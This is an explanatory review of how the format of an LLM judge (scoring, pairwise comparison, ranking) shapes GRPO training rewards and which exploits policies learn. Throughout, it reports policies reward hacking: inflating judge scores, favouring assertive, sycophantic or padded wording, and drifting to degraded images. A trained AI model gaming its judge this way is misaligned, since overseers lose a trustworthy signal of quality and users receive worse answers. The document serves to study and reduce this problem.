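# How judging format changes what reinforcement-learning policies learn to exploit

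## How a judge's verdict becomes a training reward

In reinforcement learning, the language model being trained, called the policy, writes answers to a prompt. Each answer receives a number called the reward, and an update to the model's parameters makes high-reward answers more likely in future. In mathematics and programming, a simple program can supply the reward by comparing the final result with a known solution or running the code against tests. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* that such checkers depend on problems with an accessible ground truth. Open-ended tasks, such as writing a cover letter, a short story or advice on breaking a bad habit, have no ground truth, so a second model, called the judge, reads the policy's answers, and its verdicts become the reward.

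A judge's verdict only approximates quality, so it can be raised by exploits, which are features of an answer that improve the verdict without making the answer better. Reward hacking is training that raises the reward through exploits while real quality stalls or falls. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) cites a formal definition by Skalse and colleagues, under which a proxy reward and the true reward form a hackable pair if the set of possible policies contains one that scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. Almost any judge is hackable by that standard, so the practical question is whether training actually makes the policy worse.

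In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a large open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, as a gold judge, meaning a stronger evaluator whose scores stand in for true quality. They fine-tuned smaller judges on its verdicts and then trained policies against those judges. When the smaller judges gave scores without writing out reasoning first, most policies eventually received the maximum score of 9 from them, while the gold judge's scores for the same policies rose and then fell. A larger fine-tuned judge delayed the fall but did not prevent it.

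### One prompt, three formats

Suppose a user asks for an explanation of the tides that a ten-year-old can follow, and the policy writes four answers. Answer A is correct and clear, B is correct but long-winded, C is correct but too difficult for a child, and D wrongly says that wind causes the tides.

In **absolute scoring** (also called pointwise), the judge sees one answer at a time and gives it a number or a pass/fail mark. On a scale from 0 to 9, four separate calls might return 8 for answer A, 7 for B, 6 for C and 3 for D. Scores need not be whole numbers. The gold-judge experiment weighted each possible score by the probability that the judge assigned to it, so an answer could receive 7.4 points.

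In **pairwise comparison**, the judge sees two answers to the same prompt and says which is better. Four answers make six pairs. Here A wins all three of its comparisons, B wins two, C wins one and D wins none. Each verdict records which answer is better but not by how much, so D's factual error counts only as a loss in each comparison.

In **ranking** (also called listwise), the judge sees three or more answers at once and puts them in order. Repeated pairwise comparisons can also produce a ranking, so a ranking alone is not enough to tell which method was used. But pairwise verdicts can contradict each other (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A), which is impossible in a single ordered list.

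### From verdicts to advantages

Much of the recent work on judges uses group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced for training on mathematics. Its predecessor, proximal policy optimization, needs an additional network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO does without that network. For every prompt the policy samples a group of $G$ answers, and the group's average reward serves as the yardstick. The advantage of answer $i$ is

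$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{s}$$

where $r_i$ is the answer's reward, $m$ the mean of all $G$ rewards in the group and $s$ their standard deviation. The update raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the rest. If all rewards in the group are equal, all advantages are zero and the prompt teaches the policy nothing. A variant named Dr. GRPO leaves out the division by the standard deviation, which matters because dividing by a small number magnifies small score gaps.

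*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) explains that the rewards can come from a checking program, a judge that applies a rubric, or a preference reward model. The formula is the same in each case. For the four explanations of the tides, the scores 8, 7, 6 and 3 have a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of about 1.87, so the advantages are +1.07, +0.53, 0 and −1.60. Answer C is neither reinforced nor discouraged, even though it scored 6 out of 9, because its score equals the mean.

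Pairwise verdicts need one more step, because a list of winners is not yet a reward. The usual solution is the win rate. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, use it to train an image generator, and the gold-judge experiment uses the same formula for text:

$$w_i = \frac{\text{number of groupmates that answer } i \text{ beats}}{G - 1}$$

The four answers now receive 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, which GRPO converts into advantages of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. The order is unchanged, but training now discourages C, which is merely hard to read, and D, which is wrong, is exactly as far below the middle as A is above it. A ranking also needs a rule to convert it into rewards, and the simplest one, counting the answers placed below each answer, produces the same advantages.

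If each pair of answers in a group produces exactly one win, the average win rate is 1/2, whatever the answers are like. A group of $G$ answers has $G(G-1)/2$ wins in total, and dividing by $G-1$ comparisons per answer and then by $G$ answers gives 1/2. After GRPO subtracts the mean, the average is 0. (The gold-judge paper calls the average reward "constantly zero", which is true only after this subtraction.) The calculation assumes that there are no ties and that the judge picks the same winner regardless of which answer comes first. If the trainer submits each pair in both orders and counts a win only for the answer in first place, a judge that favours the first position can give both answers a win, which raises the average above 1/2.

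As a result, the trainer can no longer tell from the average reward whether the policy is improving. Liu and colleagues therefore tracked their pairwise-trained policy's progress by comparing it with a fixed opponent, GPT-4o.

It may seem odd that training on such a reward moves the policy at all, given that the group's average can never rise. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, explain why it does. Subtracting the group mean is harmless when an answer's reward depends on that answer alone. A win rate depends on the groupmates as well, and every win for one answer is a loss for another. For GRPO without the division by the standard deviation, they prove that the expected update favours an answer according to

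$$\text{own reward} - \frac{\text{total reward of its groupmates}}{G - 1}$$

With win rates, the two quantities always add up to $G/2$, so an update that maximized the group's average would be zero. GRPO's update instead equals the answer's own expected win rate multiplied by $G/(G-1)$, minus a constant that has no effect. The policy moves towards answers the judge prefers to its current ones, in what the paper describes as a zero-sum tournament.

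### Where "relative" can enter

The words "pairwise" and "relative" cause a good deal of confusion in this literature, since they can refer to four different parts of the same training run:

- the labels from which the judge learned, which may be scores or choices between two answers;
- what the judge sees at once, which may be one answer, two, or a whole group;
- how verdicts become a number, for instance directly as a score or by way of a win rate;
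- how the optimizer normalizes, which in GRPO is always relative to the group.

The preference reward model shows why it pays to keep these apart. It learns from pairs in which a person or a stronger model has marked one answer as preferred. The standard training objective, named after Bradley and Terry, minimizes

$$-\log \sigma\big(R(x, y^+) - R(x, y^-)\big)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y^+$ the preferred answer, $y^-$ the rejected one, $R$ the model's score and $\sigma$ the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Only the difference between the two scores appears. One could add 100 to the score of every answer to a prompt and the objective would not notice the change, so a score of 7 means nothing in isolation. Once the model is in use, however, it reads a single answer and returns a single number. Its labels are relative and its judging is absolute.

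Shao and colleagues remark that group-relative advantages suit preference reward models because these models learn from comparisons. That is a sensible point about labels and normalization, but it doesn't make a preference reward model a pairwise judge, which reads two answers side by side. If a preference reward model has learned from its labels to favor long answers, that is evidence about the labels and only weak evidence about pairwise judges.

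| Set-up | Labels | What the judge sees | How the verdict becomes a number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference reward model | Choices between two answers | One answer | Score, used directly |
| Scoring judge of Liu and colleagues | Scores from 0 to 9 | One answer | Probability-weighted score |
| Comparing judge of Liu and colleagues | Choices between two answers | Two answers | Win rate within the group |
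| Scores converted to win rates | Either kind | One answer | Share of groupmates with a lower score |

GRPO normalizes within the group in every row. The last row is a hybrid in which the judge scores answers without comparing them, and a program counts how many groupmates each answer outscores. It is useful for experiments because it changes how the judge's output becomes a reward without changing the judge. Many published comparisons change more than this conversion. In their main experiment, Wang and colleagues compared a pairwise judge, using win rates, with several scoring models, so the model, its view of the images and the conversion all differed. A better result for one side does not by itself show that the format was responsible.

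### GRPO turns scores into preferences

GRPO converts a judge's absolute scores into relative ones. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, analyse GRPO's stationary policies, leaving aside clipping, which limits the size of a single update. They first observe that advantages do not change when all rewards in a group shift by a constant or are multiplied by a positive factor, so a judge that scores every answer one point higher has no effect on the update. Apart from a penalty for straying from a reference model, GRPO maximizes a group-relative preference, which is the expected standing of a new answer among $G-1$ answers from the previous version of the policy.

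The effect is strongest in a group of two, where the better answer gets an advantage of +1 and the worse one −1, whether the scores were 8 and 3 or 8 and 7.9. Because only the sign of the gap matters, the reward term of the objective becomes that of a pairwise preference method. Up to constants, it matches the one in Nash learning from human feedback, which was designed around comparisons. In larger groups, the size of the gaps matters again. In the limit of large groups, the reward term is the policy's expected reward minus that of its previous version, divided by the standard deviation of the previous version's reward. Without that division, the reward term is the ordinary expected reward used in older methods.

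Similar results hold for pass/fail rewards. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) rewrites the GRPO objective as a contrast between all correct and all incorrect answers in the group. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) shows that, again without clipping, the update is a positively weighted average of contrasts between one correct and one incorrect answer. Direct preference optimization, which trains a policy on preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model, is built from the same kind of pairwise contrast. More generally, *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) identifies GRPO's gradient as a U-statistic, a type of average over small subsets of a sample.

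An exploit such as a flattering phrase or an extra heading earns an advantage only while some answers in the group have it and others don't. Once every answer has it, the judge's bias toward it no longer affects the update, but by then the policy has learned to use it.

The format still matters even though the optimizer makes every reward relative, because the optimizer only acts on numbers the judge has already produced. A judge that scores A above B in two separate calls may still choose B when it reads both together, since the second answer changes what it pays attention to. In groups larger than two, scores also preserve distances between answers that win rates discard.

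### What each format costs

For a group of $G$ answers, absolute scoring takes $G$ judge calls. Pairwise comparison takes $G(G-1)/2$ calls if the judge sees each pair once, and $G(G-1)$ if it sees each pair in both orders, as in *Pref-GRPO*. Ranking takes one call if the whole group fits in one prompt; schemes that rank in batches or tournaments fall in between. With 8 answers, scoring takes 8 calls, comparison takes 28 or 56, and ranking takes 1. With the 64 answers per question of the original GRPO experiments, comparison would take 2,016 or 4,032. Comparing each answer with one fixed reference answer takes only $G$ calls.

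Calls also differ in length, because a comparison includes two answers and a ranking includes all of them. Reasoning before the verdict makes calls longer still. The most thorough 8-billion-parameter scoring judge in the gold-judge experiment wrote about 980 tokens of reasoning on average. On the same hardware, training with a pairwise judge took Liu and colleagues roughly six times as long as training with a scoring judge, so they kept their pairwise experiments small. As a result, they have less evidence on comparison than on scoring.

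There are three competing views on how the choice of format affects the policy. The first is that comparing answers rewards surface features such as length and polish more than scoring does, because a judge shown two answers focuses on their differences. The second is that absolute scores are the greater danger, because they inflate and drift during training until they no longer track quality. The third is that no format is safe, and the choice mainly determines which exploit the policy learns.

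## The case that comparison rewards surface features more than scoring does

Suppose the policy writes two explanations of the tides that are equally correct and equally easy for a child to follow, but one sounds more confident. A judge that scores each answer alone can give both an 8. A judge that has to pick a winner can only base the choice on tone, length or layout. The judge may have the same slight preference for confident prose in both formats, but that preference can decide the whole verdict only in a comparison.

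A simple model shows when this matters. Let the judge's impression of an answer be $q + bf$, where $q$ is the answer's quality, $f$ is 1 if the answer has a certain surface feature and 0 if it doesn't, and $b$ is the judge's bias toward that feature. Adding the feature raises a score by $b$, which may be a tenth of a point. A pairwise verdict depends only on the sign of

$$(q_1 - q_2) + b(f_1 - f_2)$$

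The bias affects the verdict only when the gap in quality is smaller than $b$. The answer with the feature then wins outright, however small $b$ is. The effect of the bias therefore depends on how often the judge compares answers of similar quality. This probably happens often in GRPO, because a single policy writes the whole group in response to a single prompt.

People seem to choose in a similar way. *What Catches the Eye?* (2026), a study of preferences between infographics, cites a finding by Koesten and colleagues that people in forced-choice tasks attend to the most conspicuous attribute first. It also cites a model by Fu and Li in which seeing items side by side, rather than one at a time, exaggerates the importance of conspicuous attributes and can even reverse which attribute matters most.

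### An early test with deceptive answers

Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, applied this argument to language-model judges. They imagine an interviewer choosing between two candidates for an engineering job who picks the more fluent speaker over the better engineer. To see whether judges make the same mistake, they used two sets of answer pairs that people had already labelled. MT-Bench has 1,131 human judgments of ordinary model answers, and LLMBar-Adversarial has 319 pairs in which one answer follows the instruction and the other looks impressive but does not. In one of the LLMBar-Adversarial pairs, the instruction asks for an example of artificial intelligence. One answer describes a robotic vacuum cleaner, and the other lists nine applications, from self-driving cars to fraud detection. When GPT-3.5 compared the two, it chose the list because it was more comprehensive.

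The percentages below show how often each judge agreed with the human label.

| Judge | Deceptive pairs, scoring | Deceptive pairs, comparison | Ordinary pairs, scoring | Ordinary pairs, comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 52.4 | 36.1 | 51.6 | 60.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.1 | 68.0 | 61.7 | 67.2 |
| GPT-4 | 82.8 | 77.7 | 54.6 | 67.9 |
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 85.9 | 52.3 | 69.4 |

Comparison did worse on the deceptive pairs and better on the ordinary ones. The disadvantage on deceptive pairs also shrank from 16 points for GPT-3.5 to 2 points for GPT-4o, which suggests that a stronger judge is harder to distract. (The results for a fifth judge, Llama 3.1 8B, differ between two of the paper's tables, so they are hard to use.)

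Part of comparison's lead on MT-Bench could come from ties, because the researchers used whole-number scores there. They checked this on 358 pairs from the RewardBench benchmark, which does not allow ties, and weighted each possible score by its probability. Comparison still led with all four judges, by 93.9% to 90.2% with GPT-4o.

Jeong and colleagues also read the explanations behind 100 wrong pairwise verdicts. In 64 of them, the judge correctly described what was wrong with the worse answer but chose it anyway. Most of these errors therefore came from how the judge weighed a flaw it had already found.

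Their repair, PREPAIR, makes the judge analyse each answer in a separate call, then choose between the two using both analyses. On the deceptive pairs, this raised GPT-3.5 from 36.1% to 54.2% and GPT-4o-mini from 68.0% to 78.1%. In a control where the judge wrote the same kind of analysis with both answers in view, they reached only 37.6% and 68.7%, so most of the gain for these two judges came from analysing the answers separately. GPT-4o gained almost nothing (85.9% to 86.2%), and the control did just as well. PREPAIR also lowered the MT-Bench results of GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini by about 3 points each. It needs one extra call per answer, but the trainer can reuse the resulting analysis in every comparison involving that answer, so a group of 8 needs 8 calls on top of the 28 comparisons.

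### The same features under both formats

Deceptive answers differ from good ones in substance as well as style. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, isolated style by having a model change only the wording of answers. They tested three kinds of wording: assertive (confident and authoritative), prolix (dense and academic) and sycophantic (extremely polite and accommodating). They told the model not to change any facts or figures and to leave errors in place.

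The judges were four open-weight models: Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5 3B and Qwen2.5 72B. When scoring, a judge rated a single answer from 1 to 7. When comparing, it chose one of two answers or declared a tie. The researchers had it judge each pair in both orders and combined the verdicts to limit any preference for the first or second position.

One dataset consisted of 400 prompts, each with a question and three formatting rules that a program could check, such as writing exactly three paragraphs or including certain keywords. The researchers told the judges to consider only these rules and to ignore length. When both the original answer and its reworded version obeyed all three rules, the correct verdict was a tie. The judges gave both answers the same score in 85% to 93% of these pairs, depending on the judge, but declared a tie in only 2% to 7% when asked to compare them. The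 larger judges mostly favoured assertive wording, and the smaller ones often favoured wordiness.

The other dataset was MT-Bench, whose open-ended answers no program can check. Here the researchers recorded which of two answers each judge preferred, then reworded the losing answer and asked the judge to choose again. They counted a flip if the reworded answer won. The table gives the percentage of flips.

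| Judge | Assertive: scoring / comparison | Prolix: scoring / comparison | Sycophantic: scoring / comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.5 / 33.3 | 8.0 / 31.0 | 10.5 / 34.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.0 / 42.5 | 12.0 / 39.0 | 7.5 / 32.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 11.0 / 41.0 | 9.0 / 35.5 | 10.5 / 37.5 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 8.5 / 25.5 | 8.0 / 35.2 | 10.2 / 36.0 |
| Average | 9.0 / 35.5 | 9.3 / 35.2 | 9.7 / 34.9 |

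Judges change their verdicts about four times as often when comparing answers as when scoring them, and the average rates are similar across surface features. Using a larger judge doesn't reliably prevent these flips. When the losing answer was made more assertive, Llama 3.3 70B flipped more often than the 3B Llama model, but the larger Qwen model flipped less often than the smaller one.

The flip rates don't establish that the judges erred, because MT-Bench has no ground truth for quality and a more confident or considerate answer may be slightly better. Tripathi and colleagues say they measured changes in the judges' behaviour, not their accuracy. They also had no neutral rewrite as a control, so rewording alone may have caused some flips. Many pairs are close in quality to begin with. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compared the same 29 pairs 50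 times each, and an average of 13.6% of verdicts went against the judge's own majority. The two answers' average scores differed by only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other, on a 10-point scale.

Tripathi and colleagues then tested whether a developer could use such rewording to climb a leaderboard. They ranked the six models that had written the MT-Bench answers by Elo, which computes a rating from wins and losses. For absolute scoring, they first converted the scores into wins and losses. They then made the answers of the three lowest-ranked models more assertive. Under comparison, GPT-3.5, Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B rose considerably, although the content of their answers had not improved. Under scoring, the lowest-ranked models moved much less.

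But scoring ranked GPT-3.5, LLaMA-13B and GPT-4 at the bottom. GPT-4 was far stronger than LLaMA-13B, so a ranking that places them together is not very informative, even if rewording hardly changes it.

### Robust or merely coarse

The main objection is that low flip rates and high tie rates don't distinguish a judge that ignores style from one whose scale is too coarse to register it. A judge that gave every answer a 7 would never flip and would tie on every pair of equal quality, but it would be useless. Coarseness also biases the flip test. With whole-number scores, an answer that trails by one point has to gain two points to win, whereas a comparison flips as soon as the judge favors the other answer even slightly.

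Tripathi and colleagues partly address this with a test that uses deliberately worse answers. For each formatting prompt, they wrote one answer that followed all three rules and others that broke one, two or all three. They then made only the rule-breaking answers assertive. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B judged the answers by comparison and by scoring. Without the assertive wording, both formats generally identified the better answer, especially when the worse one broke several rules. With the assertive wording, comparison became much less accurate, above all when the worse answer broke only one or two rules, while the accuracy of scoring hardly changed.

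The scoring judges detected a broken rule and were largely unaffected by assertive wording, which rules out the extreme objection that they are insensitive to everything. The comparison judges missed real faults, so the problem with comparison is not limited to ties.

However, a broken formatting rule is a large, explicit fault, and the judge had instructions to look for it. The test does not show whether scoring would detect a small real improvement, such as a clearer example or a better-ordered explanation. A scale can be fine enough to separate compliance from non-compliance but too coarse for the differences within a typical GRPO group. Settling this would require adding improvements and surface features of similar size to the same answers and seeing which each format rewards. The test also covered only one feature and two judges.

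*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) provides the best evidence that scores hide real differences. Landesberg had GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs of answers, both by scoring each answer and by comparing the two directly, and checked its verdicts against reference labels. GPT-5 used only about 20 values on a 0-to-100 scale and gave equal scores to 59.8% of the pairs. In direct comparison, it declared a tie for 3.9%. With ties counted as half right, accuracy was 60.5% for scoring and 80.6% for comparison.

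The most informative pairs are the 3,662 where the scores tied but the reference labels preferred one answer. When GPT-5 compared the answers directly, it picked a winner in 97.9% of these pairs, and its accuracy was 78.5%. Accuracy would have been about 50% if features unrelated to quality had determined these choices. It ranged from 66.3% where the labels were close to 94.1% where they were far apart. So even when a tie in the scores looks appropriate, there is often a real difference that the judge can detect when it reads both answers.

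Landesberg's result has limits too. His 7,000 pairs include 500 in which one answer is deliberately unhelpful, which makes the task easier. The reference labels are only a proxy for quality, and if they are biased toward the same wording as the judge, that bias counts as accuracy. Comparing all pairs also did worse than scoring in a stricter test, where GPT-4.1-mini (and GPT-5 in a smaller pilot) chose the best of four answers under a fixed token budget.

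Much of the coarseness comes from the way a judge reports its score. In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) had three recent models score 15,406 answers and calculated how many equally used levels each scale was equivalent to. A scale from 0 to 100 was equivalent to only 7 to 12 levels, because the judges gave mostly multiples of five, and a scale from 1 to 5 was equivalent to 3 or 4. Even on the 0-to-100 scale, answers tied for the top score on 40% to 47% of prompts. The format explained almost all of the variation in tie rates, and the choice of judge almost none. *Binarization Flattens the Score Space* (2026) notes more generally that on any finite scale, some changes to an answer don't change its grade.

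These results apply to judges that output a single score. Averages of the possible scores, weighted by the judge's probabilities, are nearly continuous. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) shows that these averages still identify the better answer fairly often when the most likely scores tie. The probabilities therefore contain information that is lost when only a single score is kept, though they may also contain the judge's biases. Tripathi and colleagues describe a weighted score, but their tie rates presumably refer to whole numbers, because two different texts would almost never get exactly the same weighted average. It is an open question how many of those ties would remain on a continuous scale.

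Finer reporting would not fix every weakness of scoring. A judge that sees only one answer has to rely on its own sense of what an 8 means. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) suggests that this internal scale is poorly calibrated, and that comparing answers gives the judge a more reliable basis for its decision.

### Newer judges

All four judges in Tripathi's experiment date from 2024. Several later studies repeat parts of the experiment with other judges, but none tests current judges under both formats on text answers with the same stylistic features added.

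Two studies of other media come closest to testing this, and both found the same pattern. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) tested models that judge text about images. Scoring was the most robust format, and comparison the least stable, when an answer was changed in ways that should not have affected its score. But the judges' written justifications also support the charge that scoring is coarse. When scoring, the judges often mentioned an error without lowering the score accordingly, and this happened less in comparisons. Jeong and colleagues had seen judges find a flaw and disregard it in comparisons too, so this weakness is not limited to scoring.

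*Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) studied judges of recorded speech. The judges preferred speech with richer content in 57% to 85% of comparisons, but their scores gave it no consistent advantage, and Gemini 2.5's scores tended to favor concise speech. The paper concludes that comparison often reveals preferences that scores obscure. Richer content may also be better content, in which case comparison reveals something useful.

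There is evidence that newer judges of text are less influenced by length. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) had 21 judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, compare answers from MT-Bench. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for every judge. If comparison always amplified a preference for length, one would expect a larger correlation. However, the study had no scoring condition to compare against, and it used existing answers of varying quality instead of padding one of two equal answers. Norman and colleagues caution that they tested only one rubric. They also turned off reasoning in models that normally reason before answering.

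*Judging the Judges* (2026) did use padded answers. Three judges, including a Llama model, clearly preferred the longer version, while GPT-4o was nearly neutral and Claude slightly preferred the shorter one. In the simple model above, $b$ can therefore be positive, zero or negative. Comparison magnifies whichever bias the judge has, so a policy may learn to pad its answers or to shorten them, depending on which judge it trains against.

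Newer judges also seem to declare ties more often, at least in the easiest case, where the two answers are identical. When Gondara and colleagues tested this case, DeepSeek V4 Flash declared a tie 95.8% of the time and Qwen3.5 9B 99.6%. Nemotron 3 Nano did so only 42.3% of the time and otherwise mostly chose the answer shown first, which is a purely superficial feature. Ties are harder to recognize when two equally good answers are worded differently, so these figures don't contradict the 2% to 7% that Tripathi and colleagues found.

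### From verdicts to updates

The experiments of Jeong, Tripathi and Landesberg show which answers a judge prefers among fixed candidates. None involved training a policy, so they don't show whether a policy would discover and exploit those preferences. The way GRPO processes rewards also complicates the argument.

Suppose four answers are equally good, but one is more assertive. If the judge gives whole-number scores, all four may get a 7, and the policy learns nothing from them. With probability-weighted scores, the assertive answer might get 7.3 and the others 7.1. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores, which is tiny here, so the assertive answer gets an advantage of +1.73. With a pairwise judge that always picks the assertive answer and orders the other three arbitrarily, it gets +1.34, as answer A did in the tides example. In this case, probability-weighted scoring rewards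 assertive wording more than comparison does.

Dr. GRPO omits the division, so the two formats differ again. With weighted scores, the assertive answer gets an advantage of +0.15, far less than an answer would gain by avoiding a real error worth a point or two. With comparison, its win rate of 1 gives it an advantage of +0.5, the same as the winner would get in a group with large differences in quality. The case against comparison is therefore strongest when the optimizer preserves the size of score gaps, or when the judge rounds its scores and small biases disappear. Rounding also erases small improvements, so the policy has no incentive to make them.

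Gondara and colleagues trained models on the judges' choices, though without reinforcement learning. They used each format to select answers from a fixed pool, then fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on each set of selections. The selected answers differed largely between formats, and both comparative formats were biased toward one position. Yet the resulting models performed about equally well, and no format beat another according to more than one of the four evaluation judges. The experiment was too small to detect differences below roughly 3 to 5 percentage points in win rate. The model also could not adapt to the judge, because the judge never evaluated anything the model wrote during training.

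## The case that absolute scores inflate and drift under training

Absolute scores, unlike win rates, can rise across a whole group. In the gold-judge experiment, most policies reached the maximum score of 9 even though their answers didn't merit it. On the second view, this inflation makes the rest of training more dangerous. As more answers approach the top of the scale, their scores bunch together, and the remaining differences have less and less to do with quality. GRPO magnifies those differences, so further training shifts the policy's answers towards whatever the judge happens to score slightly higher.

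### How small gaps become large advantages

Suppose a judge scores four answers 8.9, 9.0, 9.0 and 9.1. Their standard deviation is about 0.07, so GRPO computes advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. A group with scores of 3, 5, 5 and 7 gets the same advantages, although the gap between its best and worst answers is twenty times as wide.

Suppose the judge adds a tenth of a point to any answer that contains a certain stock phrase. In the group with scores from 3 to 7, that bonus is worth about 0.07 in advantage. In the crowded group it is worth 1.41, the whole distance between an average answer and the best one, so the same bias has twenty times the effect. Under Dr. GRPO, the bonus is worth 0.1 in both groups.

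Dividing rewards by their group's standard deviation can exaggerate small differences, especially when the rewards are finely graded. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) notes that a group of up to 16 pass/fail marks has a standard deviation of at least 0.24 unless all the marks agree, whereas finely graded rewards have no such minimum. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) calculates that when a language model recommends items and is rewarded for each one according to how many of 40 respondents named it, a single vote can earn the same advantage as 40 votes. In one run, a measure of the policy's distance from its reference model jumped from 0.6 to 47 after about 850 steps. Another model trained normally once the researchers controlled length, so they describe the calculation as a worst case.

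Rounding scores to whole numbers removes many small gaps but magnifies the ones that remain. If three answers get an 8 and one gets a 9, the 9 receives a normalized advantage of +1.73, regardless of why it scored higher.

Some small gaps are noise. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) notes that a judge may score the same content differently when its presentation changes, and that GRPO then uses the true gap plus this error. Suppose the errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of half a point, and the group has eight answers. An answer that is truly one point above the group's mean gets a positive advantage about 98% of the time, but an answer that is truly a tenth of a point above it gets one only about 58% of the time.

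Random scoring errors slow training, but they mostly cancel out over many prompts, so they don't teach a policy an exploit on their own. A judge's consistent preference for a phrase or style pushes the policy in the same direction every time, so trainers should worry about small score gaps that come from such a preference.

Dividing by the standard deviation can do damage even when the reward is unbiased. *AlphaBet* (2026) trained a language model to forecast events, using rewards that are highest on average for a forecaster who reports honest probabilities. With the division, the model's probabilities became steadily less reliable, mainly because it grew overconfident, but the outcome it rated most likely was correct about as often as before.

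In other cases the division does little visible harm. It made almost no difference in most of the simulated control tasks in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) drops it from its method because it amplifies noise in finely graded rewards. But the paper's baseline, which kept the division and trained on reward-model scores, raised the AlpacaEval win rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 31.9% to 48.7%.

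Magnifying small gaps between scores makes sense if those gaps reflect quality. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) treats crowded scores as a loss of information and stretches them within each group, with a safeguard that prevents a group from getting full credit when every answer in it fails an essential criterion. Landesberg found that direct comparison usually identified the better of two answers with tied scores, which suggests that there are often real differences to recover. The case against scores therefore needs the further premise that late in training the gaps come mostly from the judge's biases.

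### What win rates change

The table compares scores with win rates for one group with an outlier and one group of near ties.

| Scores | Advantages from scores | Advantages from win rates | Advantages from scores without the division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 20 | −0.70, −0.57, −0.45, +1.72 | −1.34, −0.45, +0.45, +1.34 | −5.5, −4.5, −3.5, +13.5 |
| 8.98, 8.99, 9.01, 9.02 | −1.26, −0.63, +0.63, +1.26 | −1.34, −0.45, +0.45, +1.34 | −0.02, −0.01, +0.01, +0.02 |

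When win rates replace scores in the first group, the top answer's advantage falls from 1.72 to 1.34, and the third answer's rises from −0.45 to +0.45. Training on scores discourages every answer except the outlier, while training on win rates also encourages the third answer, which beat two of its groupmates. If the score of 20 comes from an exploit, using win rates limits how much the policy can gain from it. The reduction is greater in larger groups. With eight answers, a lone outlier's advantage can reach 2.65 with scores but only 1.53 with win rates if there are no ties.

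In the second group, win rates offer no protection. The top answer leads by only a hundredth of a point, but its advantage is slightly larger with win rates than with scores. The squared advantages in a group always add up to $G$ after the division (unless all rewards are equal), so replacing scores with win rates can only redistribute that total among the answers. The same holds for rewards derived from a ranking of the whole group.

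Dividing by the standard deviation already dampens outliers somewhat, because one extreme score also increases the standard deviation. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this effect to explain why policies trained with GRPO were slower to exploit a template with an extreme reward than policies trained with RLOO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation. But DAPO does divide by it and still fared about as badly as RLOO with a 2-billion-parameter model, so the division can't be the whole explanation.

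### Pref-GRPO and its ablation

The best-known test of this view comes from image generation, where Wang and colleagues designed Pref-GRPO to remove what they call an "illusory advantage", a large advantage that rests on a negligible difference in score. They trained FLUX.1-dev, an open image generator, on 5,000 prompts with eight images per prompt. The baseline runs used scores from HPSv2, HPSv2 with CLIP (a model that measures how well an image matches a text), or UnifiedReward. Pref-GRPO instead used win rates from UnifiedReward-Think, which reasons about two images and picks one.

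In training with HPSv2, the scores kept rising while the colours became oversaturated, and image quality collapsed at around step 160. With UnifiedReward, the images gradually turned unnaturally dark. HPSv2's scores were more tightly clustered and its policy deteriorated sooner, as would be expected from magnification. However, two reward models are too few to establish a pattern.

The main evaluation, UniGenBench, has 600 prompts broken down into specific requirements, such as the number of objects or the text on a sign. Gemini 2.5 Pro checks each requirement, and its judgments matched those of the majority of human annotators 83% of the time. GenEval is an older benchmark of the same kind.

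| Training reward | UniGenBench | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| None (FLUX.1-dev) | 61.30 | 62.92 |
| HPSv2 scores | 58.77 | 59.31 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 67.28 |
| UnifiedReward scores converted to win rates | 64.32 | 68.13 |
| Win rates from UnifiedReward-Think | 69.46 | 70.53 |

In the fourth row, UnifiedReward still scored each image separately, as in the third, and only the reward calculation changed. Wang and colleagues report that this change alone substantially reduced the drift towards dark images. They conclude that relative rewards are the key stabilizing factor and recommend converting scores to relative rewards to anyone who has only a scoring model.

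That conclusion is reasonable for the drift, although the evidence is mainly sample images. On UniGenBench, however, converting the scores added only 0.70 points. Switching to the pairwise judge added another 5.14, but that step changed both the judge model and its input.

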